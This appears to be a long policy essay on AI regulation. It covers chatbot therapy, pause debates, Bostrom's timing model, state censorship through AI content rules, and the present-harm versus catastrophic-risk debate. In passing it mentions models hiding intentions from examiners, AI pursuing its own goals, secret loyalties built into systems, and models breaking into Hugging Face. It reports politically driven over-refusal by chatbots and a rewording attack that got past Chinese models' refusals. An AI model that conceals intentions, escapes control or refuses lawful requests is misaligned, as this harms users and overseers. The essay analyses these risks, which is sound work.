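One good trial suggests that the law may block something useful. Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College randomly assigned 210 adults with mental health problems to Therabot, a chatbot that Dartmouth researchers had built, or to a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms among Therabot's users with depression had fallen by 51% on average, a larger improvement than among people on the waiting list. But people on a waiting list receive no treatment, so the trial does not show that Therabot works as well as a therapist. Staff also watched the conversations and could step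 in.

Commercial chatbots have no such supervision. In a 2025 study led from Stanford University, Jared Moore and colleagues described a test in which a user says he has just lost his job and asks which bridges in New York are tall. Some chatbots missed the hint of suicide and listed bridges.

The Illinois law treats a tested product such as Therabot much like an untested one. Residents with depression can still confide in a general-purpose chatbot that isn't sold as therapy, so strict enforcement could push people from a specialised service to a general one with less evidence behind it. Exempting products that had passed a supervised trial would avoid much of this problem while still restricting untested ones.

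### When caution prevented harm

In September 1960, an American company asked the FDA for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative that was already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly refused to approve it without better evidence. Late in 1961, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. The FDA counted only 17 in the United States, where the company had given doctors samples for testing.

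Kelsey first worried about nerve damage in adults. An expected-loss calculation in 1960 would probably have left out the birth defects, and it might have favoured approval. Requiring evidence can protect people from dangers that no one has thought of yet, which is a serious limit on the two-error calculation for any new technology.

The people who benefit from caution are also hard to see. Nobody can name the American children who escaped harm because Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide. The drug became famous only because other countries had approved it, and the harm there showed what would have happened in the United States. If every country had waited and a trial had quietly exposed the danger, critics might have remembered the episode as a pointless delay.

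A freeze can also apply to one company instead of a whole technology. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits that month and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. No one knows how many injuries the suspension prevented, but residents kept most of the benefit of driverless taxis because Waymo went on operating in the same city.

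### How a temporary pause could become indefinite

Proposals to pause frontier development differ from bans on particular uses. They would stop companies from building more capable models but leave today's chatbots, taxis and medical tools on the market, so any benefits they delay would come from systems that do not exist yet. Their supporters fear an irreversible catastrophe, so experience with withdrawing bad drugs is a poor guide. A government could consistently welcome driverless taxis and restrict frontier training, or do the opposite if it thought catastrophic risk was remote.

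Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, worried that a pause might never end. He defined an indefinite pause as legal restrictions, with no fixed end date, that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with a free market. He put the chance of such a pause at between 10% and 50%.

A legislature could enact such a ban directly, as many have done for human cloning. It could also extend a pause meant to be short. Germany's nuclear phase-out began this way in 2011, with a moratorium that was supposed to last three months. Or regulators could keep tightening the rules until nobody found it worthwhile to build. American law still allows new nuclear plants, but the country's nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990.

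Barnett expected governments to extend an AI pause by default. If the law required companies to prove that a model was safe, they might fail for decades, because a model could hide its intentions even under close examination. Waiting would also make it more frightening to resume, because chips and training methods might improve during the pause and let developers make a sudden leap once it ended. Officials who foresaw the leap might extend the pause again. Each additional year of safety research would bring smaller gains, while the losses from delay might grow. He also thought that enforcing a ban for more than a few decades might require a global police state.

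Barnett lists the pause on some recombinant DNA experiments among the moratoriums that ended quickly. Biologists paused this work, which combines genes from different organisms, in 1974 and resumed it once they had agreed on rules for containing the organisms. The precedent suggests that a pause should include conditions for ending it that a developer could meet. The precedent is less reassuring if, as he argues, nobody knows how to test an AI model for hidden intentions.

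Jeffrey Heninger replies to Barnett and others in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023). He asks what someone in 1978 would have predicted if told that no new American nuclear plant would both start and finish construction before 2023. They might have predicted a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a dictatorship. In fact, regulation made new plants uneconomic, and the rest of society carried on. Growth was probably slower as a result, but other industries continued to innovate.

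Heninger gives several more cases. Opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even research into geoengineering, which would deliberately alter the climate. Regulators have almost eliminated trials that infect volunteers to test vaccines. Few of these restrictions needed extraordinary powers. He also doubts that research simply moves abroad when one country restricts it, because centres of innovation are hard to rebuild.

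He admits the evidence has limits. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons and went on developing them. Most of his examples cover about 50 years, which is weak evidence that a ban could last 1,000. AI is also easier to copy and to work on remotely than most technologies. But only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments could enforce a rule through them.

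Heninger's nuclear example counters the fear of dystopia, but it does not show that stopping a technology does little harm. Germany also phased out nuclear power without becoming a dystopia, yet the phase-out cost billions of euros a year, largely through deaths that few people noticed. Heninger could accept this and still prefer a long pause, because he was comparing the harm from a pause with a risk of human extinction, which one of the writers he answers had put at about 20%.

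### Bostrom's model of delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate how long a pause should last. He compares launching superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and ageing, so not launching it also puts lives at risk.

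His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching raises average life expectancy as long as

(1 − risk of killing everyone) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97%. The result depends on the enormous prize. If a successful launch gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the same calculation would allow a risk of at most 33%. The 97% figure describes a gamble that would raise average life expectancy, which is different from a gamble that people ought to accept.

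A second model allows for waiting while researchers make the system safer. Each year of delay removes a share of the remaining risk, but some people die before they can benefit. The best wait, in years, is

(1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)].

Here p is the initial risk and r is the rate at which safety work shrinks it. The death rate is m₀ before a successful launch, or 1/40 a year, and m₁ after it, or 1/1,400 a year. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice in the model is to launch at once. In effect, it is better to keep waiting while another year of safety work reduces people's chance of dying by more than the year's delay adds to it.

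With a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives these results.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

The best wait is longest when progress in reducing risk is moderate, because very slow progress makes waiting pointless and very fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary. With a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, the best wait is only about eight months.

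Bostrom then argues that people who care less about the distant future should usually wait longer to launch, because they put less value on centuries of extra life. People who dislike gambling with their lives should also wait longer, while those who expect life to become much better should launch sooner. He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the finished system. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deployment.

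The model's result depends almost entirely on whose lives it counts. It counts only people alive today, not the future generations that extinction would prevent. Two decades earlier, Bostrom gave those generations full weight and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He argued, as Barnett recounts, that a delay of more than 10 million years might be justified if it cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

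### Whether a real pause would resemble the model

Governments cannot simply choose a launch date, and Bostrom lists ways a pause could go wrong. If it came too early, people might see no benefit and refuse to pause later, when it mattered. Poor rules might slow useful applications and overload safety teams with compliance work without reducing the danger, which would be a clear case of strong but misdirected governance. A pause might also leave the world exposed for longer to the misuse of existing AI, or cause a recession that made politics more hostile. AI development might move to military projects or less careful countries. Bostrom concludes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

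Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* drew strong objections. The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, treats it as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. That reading is fair to Bostrom's advice to reach advanced AI quickly, but less fair to his advice to slow down before deploying it. In an online discussion, one reader complained that the paper assumed away most of the moral and practical problems, and feared that people would quote it as general support for moving faster despite its caveats.

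Other critics called the list of failures a caricature. They said much of it describes a pause that failed because companies evaded the rules or continued in secret, which is no argument against a pause that holds. They added that the world economy grew without superintelligence before, and that governments control nuclear material and chemical weapons without a global dictatorship. The lack of a fixed end date did not trouble them, because they would end the pause when the world agreed to end it.

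These replies are strongest against the predictions of recession and tyranny. The point about failed pauses is weaker, because a legislature cannot be sure that a law will produce a working pause. It has to weigh the chance that the law will hold against the chance that it will lead to evasion or paperwork. Bostrom's preferred course involves the same uncertainty. He favours a brief pause at the last stage, and notes that the leading developer could pause alone by giving up some of its lead, but that current leads are a few months at most. A longer halt would need rivals to stop together, perhaps with inspectors checking that their largest data centres were idle, and governments would have to prepare those inspections before the systems were ready.

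## The view that AI rules strengthen state control over speech and politics

Critics fear that officials will use AI safety powers to control what people say and how they organise. Many of the powers that safety advocates want governments to have could be used for both purposes. For example, a government that can inspect data centres to enforce a pause can also find out who relies on them. China has gone furthest, but similar disputes have begun in the United States, the EU and Britain.

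### Four instruments and their two uses

| Instrument | Use for safety | Use for political control |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of models | Officials know whom to contact when a model proves dangerous | Officials know whom to press when a chatbot embarrasses them |
| Testing before release | Testers look for help with weapons or break-ins | Testers look for criticism of the leadership |
| Content standards | Models refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent | Models refuse to explain how to organise a petition |
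| User identification | Police trace a fraudster | Police trace a dissident |

A law's wording often doesn't settle how officials will use it. A ban on content that threatens social stability could cover both a fake video of a dam bursting and a true report of a strike. The questions a regulator's testers ask and the cases it pursues show its aim more clearly.

### China's content rules

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to companies that offer AI-generated text, images or other content to the mainland public, but not to research or internal tools. Article 4 requires services to uphold "Core Socialist Values". It prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, along with content that promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred or obscenity.

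A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report it to the authorities. If customers use the service to break the law, the provider must act against them, keep the records and report the violation. A separate regulation on deepfakes, in force since January 2023, requires providers to verify users' real identities.

Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that companies have to do this before release and that 238 services completed the process in 2024. The government's first draft, from April 2023, was stricter and would have put every model through a government review, according to The Decoder's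 *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism*.

In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical standard that turned these duties into a test. The standard lists 31 risks, and a company must write at least 2,000 questions that cover them all. The company also needs at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second.

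Some of the questions a model should answer are about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a chatbot can't pass by avoiding politics altogether. Its developer has to teach it acceptable answers.

The regulator enforces these rules. Pan and Xu cite a Carnegie Endowment account of compliance audits that focused on politically sensitive questions. After a campaign from April to July 2025 against AI abuse, the regulator reported that companies had become better at blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content".

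Much of the Chinese system has little to do with politics. Only eight of the standard's 31 risks come under socialist values, and even those include terrorism and obscenity. Nine others concern discrimination. The Interim Measures require providers to protect personal information, prevent minors from becoming addicted, and label generated images and video. The labels make some kinds of fraud harder.

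China's rules on AI services that imitate human companions took effect on 15 July 2026. The December 2025 draft would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours, have a person take over if a user threatened suicide, and get a guardian's consent before offering minors emotional companionship. It would also have banned content that endangers national security or spreads rumours.

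China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, discusses the loss of human control over AI. But the framework is guidance, while the content rules are binding. If auditors mostly check political answers, companies have good reason to concentrate on those, whatever else the standard lists. Someone who worries most about catastrophic risk could therefore consider China's AI governance strong but misdirected, even though Chinese officials have written about that risk.

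### What Chinese models refuse to say

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

The Chinese models gave completely inaccurate answers 8% to 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the other models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

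These differences could come from training data instead of deliberate restrictions, because decades of censorship have removed many subjects from Chinese websites. If so, the models should refuse much less in English. They did refuse less, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. The gap between Chinese and foreign models also narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before the Interim Measures took effect, refused least. Pan and Xu caution that they have not shown that regulation caused the refusals. They add that ChatGLM's academic origins might explain its lower refusal rate.

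Refusal rates also depend heavily on the questions asked. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) covered a wider range of topics and found that DeepSeek refused only 2.5% of requests in English and 2.7% in Chinese. The refusals were concentrated on subjects such as freedom of speech in China, so a user who never asked about Chinese politics might not notice them.

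In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more precise test, using requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity that differed only in the place names and the word for the government. A model that is cautious about all politics should refuse each version equally often. The models refused the following shares of the English requests.

| Developers | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
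|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, a Chinese model, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city. When the request named Chinese cities, it referred the user to official channels.

The Chinese models were also more sensitive to organising than to criticism. They refused 24% of pro-government requests when the user only wanted to express an opinion, and 54% when the user wanted to mobilise others. Earlier researchers found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors left up much harsh criticism but removed posts that might mobilise people.

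Yet the models also refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. Liu and colleagues point out that such broad refusals can work against the rulers, who use criticism to learn where officials are failing. The models may refuse this broadly because companies are more afraid of being punished for allowing too much than for refusing too much. The standard's 5% limit on wrongful refusals may do little to change this, because companies write the test questions themselves.

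In Chinese, 23% of the models' political answers were evasive, compared with 2% in English, so an audit that counted only outright refusals would miss many of the evasive ones. In a separate, preliminary test, an automated search reworded requests that Chinese models had refused in English and eventually got answers to 74.5% of them. The restrictions are therefore weak against a determined user, but few people will try dozens of rewordings to get help with a flyer.

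### Restrictions outside China

Some restrictions are filters on a company's service, and others are part of the model itself. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a filter that made DeepSeek's service return the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine avoids this kind of filter. But *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 inherit its restrictions. A foreign company could build a product on such a model and unknowingly pass Chinese censorship on to its customers.

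Western models have a similar problem. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, published in July 2026, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models, most of them American. It sent requests from Australia for flyers and poems that criticised governments and leaders. The models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% about countries that restrict it. The Associated Press gives the example of Claude, which wrote pamphlets against Donald Trump and King Charles but not against the king of Thailand or China's leader (Tang, 2026, *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*).

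The Oversight Board could not determine why the models refused. They may have learned restrictions from their training data, or their developers may have worried about endangering users. No Chinese or Thai regulator had to approve these American models, so a refusal to criticise a government is not by itself evidence that that government's AI law is working.

Political slant is harder to attribute than refusal. For *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and judged how favourable each description was. The results differed between Chinese, Russian, Arabic and Western models, but American models also differed from one another on progressive values. Governments can cite such differences when they claim that AI needs political correction.

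### "Woke AI" and the American government

In July 2025, President Trump signed the *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), which directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order calls for historical accuracy, scientific objectivity and honesty about uncertainty, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma.

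The order has a reasonable defence. A government has to choose what it buys, and few taxpayers want an official chatbot to invent history for a political cause. The order does not ban the private sale of any model. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) notes that the order says the government should hesitate to regulate private models.

But a developer may find it cheaper to adjust one model for everyone than to maintain a separate government version. The neutrality requirement could then shape the answers that private customers receive. A company might also drop lawful answers that annoy the administration, because it can't be sure how officials will judge neutrality.

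In July 2026, a proposal from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, extended the dispute to the private market. The proposed policy statement said that companies that secretly distort their models' answers for ideological purposes could be deceiving consumers. The principle is ordinary, since a company that advertises objective answers and deliberately sells slanted ones misleads its customers.

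PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem* points out that the FTC has no test for distinguishing an honest mistake from a deliberate distortion. Without one, officials could investigate the companies whose answers they dislike. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls the agency's premise speculative and contrasts it with the Oversight Board's measurements.

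The FTC also argued that federal law can override state laws that force companies to alter truthful answers, citing Colorado's repealed law against discrimination by AI. Each side accuses the other of using law to put politics into AI models. The agency has not finalized its proposal, so for now the proposal is evidence of what officials want to do, not of strong enforcement.

### European and British online safety law

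In Europe, critics worry more about companies removing too much content to avoid fines than about official lists of forbidden opinions. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include harm to elections and public debate. The AI Act uses the same term for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Future of Free Speech's *AI Laws and Chatbots Face a Global Free Speech Test* (2025) warns that companies may restrict lawful political content to avoid accusations of neglecting such a risk.

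This is a plausible incentive, but the press release does not measure how often companies act on it. The laws also contain limits. The Digital Services Act counts harm to freedom of expression as a systemic risk in its own right. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI concentrates on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Of these, manipulation is the most likely to affect ordinary political speech. The EU issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, penalising X for misleading verification badges and poor transparency, not for anything its users had said.

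Britain's Online Safety Act lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. In 2022 the government dropped a plan to make platforms deal with content that was legal but harmful to adults, but the act still requires them to protect children from some lawful material, often by checking users' ages. After these duties took effect in July 2025, BBC journalists found that some platforms were hiding posts about the wars in Ukraine and Gaza from people who had not proved their age. Ofcom has said that the act also covers some AI chatbots, such as those that let users share output with one another, so AI companies have the same incentive to restrict too much.

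Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) compared AI law and free expression in six jurisdictions for The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University. The United States scored highest at 93.8%, followed by the EU at 91.3%, then Brazil, South Korea and India, with China last at 12%. The comparison predates the FTC's proposal. The think tank exists to promote free speech, so another organisation might give more weight to protecting people from abuse.

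### Who can challenge the rules

The larger difference between these countries is what happens when officials go too far. An American company can sue under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes on those grounds. A procurement rule is harder to challenge, because a company that wants the contract may comply without objecting.

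European companies can appeal to the EU's courts, and social media users have a right to an explanation when a platform removes their posts. British courts can review Ofcom's decisions but cannot strike down an act of Parliament. Someone whose chatbot declines to write a political poem generally has no comparable right to an explanation in the EU or Britain.

Chinese companies can formally contest administrative decisions, but the courts answer to the Communist Party. The *Interim Measures* let users report services that break the rules and require providers to handle complaints, but create no right to challenge a refusal. Journalists can do little to expose abuses either. Reporters Without Borders ranked China 178th of 180 countries for press freedom in 2025. The United States ranked 57th, which is low for a democracy, but its newspapers and campaign groups openly attacked the FTC's proposal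 within weeks.

### When powers against catastrophe entrench a government

Proposals to prevent catastrophe raise the same concern on a larger scale. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) supports building regulatory capacity but warns that it "can be used for bad ends". A government that can monitor in detail how people use AI might violate their rights, especially once AI is part of everyday life.

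Caputo also explains why monitoring might spread. As long as the best models need enormous training runs, regulators can watch a few large companies and leave users alone. If smaller companies learn to build equally capable models by other means, regulators have to watch many more of them. China's algorithm registry, which began in 2021 and gradually expanded to include frontier models, shows how such a system can grow.

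Opponents of strict controls on computing power go further, arguing that whoever ran a worldwide system of chip control would have great power, because enforcement would have to be severe and so much of the economy would depend on the chips. A leader who wanted to stay in office could deny computing power to political opponents and reserve the best AI for the police. If AI then made the regime impossible to overthrow, it might last indefinitely, which some think could be worse than extinction.

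AI chips have many legitimate uses, and there is no known way to detect only the dangerous ones while keeping everyone else's work private. Critics therefore reject the comparison with uranium that supporters of chip control often make, since a government can restrict uranium without monitoring the people who use electricity from nuclear plants. Their objection is strongest against controls that reach ordinary users. It is weaker against export restrictions or requiring cloud companies to know their largest customers, and some of these critics accept both.

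The main reply is that leaving AI unregulated could also concentrate power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that a small group could use advanced AI to seize a country. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who might refuse to obey, and AI could replace them. A company might also build secret loyalties into systems it sold to the army. Regulators who inspected frontier models could look for such loyalties. Without inspections, people outside the company might never find out about them.

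Some invented numbers show how much this reply matters. Suppose that a catastrophe and a permanent dictatorship would be equally bad and could not both happen.

| | Catastrophe | Permanent dictatorship | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| No strict controls | 10% | 4% | 14% |
| Strict controls | 5% | 7% | 12% |

A critic who assumed that dictatorship was impossible without the controls would compare a total risk of 12% with them to 10% without them, and reject them. Adding the 4% risk of dictatorship from unregulated AI raises the second figure to 14%, which favors the controls. But if dictatorship were twice as bad as the catastrophe, the weighted totals would be 18 without controls and 19 with them, and the critic would be right to reject them. Nobody knows the real figures, and they would differ between a country with independent courts and one without.

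### Narrow mandates, judicial review and expiry dates

Legislators can try to reduce the danger before they give a regulator new powers. A narrow mandate could let the regulator test whether models help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or pose a risk of loss of control, but forbid it to test their political opinions. However, a regulator limited to a short list of dangers may have no power to act on a new one. Caputo would place the burden on large developers rather than users, which would also give officials less personal information to misuse.

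Judicial review lets a court overrule officials who exceed their mandate, but only if somebody knows enough to sue. A user who gets a vague refusal can't tell whether a government requested the refusal. The Oversight Board therefore recommends that AI companies publish government requests that affect their models and tell users when a legal restriction has shaped an answer.

An expiry date forces a legislature to vote again if it wants to keep a power. The record of such clauses is mixed. Section 702 of America's Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, and sometimes sweeps in Americans' messages too. Congress passed it with an expiry date in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The deadlines did force public debates, and the 2024 renewal was for only two years. Expiry dates on AI rules also carry the opposite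 risk, because a divided legislature could fail to renew a rule against a lasting danger.

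## Present harms or catastrophic risks: opposite views of what regulation neglects

A legislature that gives an AI regulator a narrow mandate must choose which dangers it covers. Two groups of critics think legislators choose badly, but for opposite reasons. One group says that talk of catastrophe distracts lawmakers from discrimination, surveillance, bad working conditions and the power of a few companies. The other says that governments focus on bias reports and content labels and leave systems that could cause mass deaths largely unregulated.

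### The case for present harms

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute, a research group that treats corporate power as the central problem of AI, replied that people were using a "ghost story" to hijack the debate about regulation. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, said that putting hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts money and legislators' attention. *Nature* made the same complaint in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee also warned policymakers against distraction but conceded that nobody could rule out catastrophe.

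In 2024, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argued that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, whereas engineers can test a product with a defined use. They therefore urged researchers to stop trying to build artificial general intelligence and to work on defined tasks instead. In their view, companies use the language of safety to avoid answering for the harm their products already do.

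Gebru also founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares DAIR's statement of principles with texts from other camps. DAIR wants marginalised communities to help decide what engineers build, and wants people to be able to refuse a harmful system even if it is technically feasible.

This group does not necessarily defend the audit laws that its opponents mock. AI Now warned in 2023 that audits of algorithms could entrench large companies and distract from stronger measures.

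### The case for catastrophic risk

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in AI safety, expects AI that surpasses human intelligence to pursue its own goals. MIRI believes such a system would disempower or kill humanity, either deliberately or as a side effect. It wants governments to agree on an "off switch", the ability to halt or strictly limit AI development everywhere.

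People who are much less pessimistic than MIRI also think the law neglects these dangers. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wrote in *Science* in 2024 that existing governance efforts lacked the institutions to prevent misuse and barely addressed autonomous systems.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) gives some support to that complaint. It surveys rules on four subjects: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting and monitoring dangerous conduct, and reporting serious incidents. Only the EU has binding general AI law on all four. Japan and Kenya address all four but have no binding law on any of them.

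### Ordinary technology and overlooked habits

Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the forecast behind fears of catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. Inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to change how they work each take time, and hospitals and banks adopt new tools slowly because mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the largest effects to arrive over decades, which would give governments time to respond with ordinary regulation.

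They worry about bias, job losses and concentrated power, but also discuss misuse, accidents and arms races. They would put many defences outside the model. A request to a chatbot for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, but an email provider can filter out fraud whoever wrote it. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few trusted developers, because this would concentrate power and leave society exposed if one of those developers failed. They prefer resilience, their term for strengthening society's ability to withstand harm from any source.

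Their argument is strongest for dangers that depend on wide adoption. It is weaker for dangers from a developer's most capable models running inside its own systems, as OpenAI's were before they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Slow adoption by hospitals does not limit that kind of accident, although better ordinary security might.

Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue in *Brainrot* that AI developers and researchers have overlooked two other harms: deskilling (the loss of abilities that people stop practising once AI does the work) and addiction to chatbots. They searched the technical documents of seven families of AI models, including GPT, Claude and DeepSeek, for keywords. The documents regularly discussed discrimination, and had covered cyberattacks and weapons more in the previous two years. They rarely discussed mental health or the effects of relying on AI.

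Chalkidis and Søgaard found the same gap in research. Of about 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025, only ten concerned threats to cognition or mental health. The two suggest that developers are concentrating on risks that the law already covers and that are easy to detect in a single answer. Dependence develops over months of conversations, so a test of one answer will miss it. But they searched by keyword, so they may have missed papers that discuss the problem in other words, and they did not examine laws.

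### Which risks appear in AI law

The best evidence on which risks AI law focuses on comes from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, bills and other policy documents at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The AI Risk Initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used a language model to record which of 24 risks each document addresses. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results for 684 American federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and January 2026.

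The model scored each document on each risk. A score of 1 means the document does not mention the risk. A score of 2 means it mentions the risk in a few sentences at most, without specific countermeasures. A score of 3 requires explicit measures with clear procedures, usually in a paragraph or more. A general description of an agency's duties does not count, because the document has to address the risk itself.

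| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of the 684 | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 |
| Unreliable or incapable systems | 261 | 38.2% | 71 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 26.9% | 48 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and mass influence | 130 | 19.0% | 50 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 48 |
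| Discrimination | 87 | 12.7% | 37 |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 | 12.0% | 24 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5.3% | 7 |
| Concentrated power | 21 | 3.1% | 1 |

A document can address several risks, so the shares overlap. More documents mention weapons and mass harm than discrimination, so the figures do not show a federal government preoccupied with bias. They do not show one preoccupied with doomsday either, since MIRI's main fear, AI that pursues its own goals, appears in 38 documents. AI Now's main concern, concentrated power, appears in 21. Both groups can fairly say that federal policy neglects what they care about most.

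Overreliance appears about as often as discrimination, which suggests that legislators have paid more attention to dependence on AI than developers have. But this category includes people trusting a faulty system in an emergency, as well as deskilling and addiction.

The documents also concentrate on government. National security appears in 415 of them and other public administration in 392, while finance appears in only 93. Yet in a separate survey of 272 experts, the typical rating for finance was "extremely vulnerable" for 17 of the 24 risks. Banks are already subject to many general regulations, so Hung and colleagues treat the gap as a reason to investigate and do not claim that finance is underregulated.

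AGORA mostly leaves out general law. American discrimination law applies to hiring software even though Congress wrote it long before such software existed. No comparable body of older law deals with AI that escapes its developer's control. The table therefore probably understates legal protection against present harms more than it does protection against loss of control.

The counts have other weaknesses. They include proposals that never became law, and they give a narrow bill the same weight as a major executive order. MIT found that the language model tended to overstate what documents covered. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, which describes the coding of more than 950 documents, lists "governance failure" among the most covered risks. But MIT's *AI Governance Map* warns that the model misinterpreted this category so badly that the result is unreliable.

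State law gives the catastrophic-risk camp a better argument. American states enacted almost 150 AI laws in 2025, according to LawAI. Nearly all states prohibit nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, and more than half restrict deceptive AI-generated election material. Laws covering frontier developers, such as California's SB 53, are much rarer.

Oldenburg and Papyshev say that research on present harms informed the EU's AI Act, which they describe as focused on those harms rather than speculative ones. This fits the Act's rules on hiring and credit. But Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Does AI Success Look Like?* that the Act also has separate duties for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks.

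*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* tried to measure whether rules can be enforced as well as which risks they cover. It scored 21 sets of rules against 29 risks, giving 3 points only to rules with some means of enforcement. The average score was 0.64. Economic and social risks scored close to zero, while the strongest coverage of frontier risks came from companies' voluntary policies. The scores are one person's judgements, but they again give both camps grounds for complaint.

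### Where the money and penalties go

Judging by two public bodies, Britain gives more money to work on catastrophic AI risks and more legal power to work on discrimination. The AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, has received roughly £66 million a year. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law across the whole economy, has received about £17 million. But the commission can investigate employers and take them to court, while the institute cannot order a company to do anything.

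In the United States, people have mostly used older laws to penalise present harms. In 2023, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law obtained $365,000 from iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose software automatically rejected older applicants. LawAI reports that a private lawsuit over the photographs Clearview AI had collected for face recognition led to a $50 million settlement. The plaintiffs relied on an Illinois biometric data law and other states' privacy laws.

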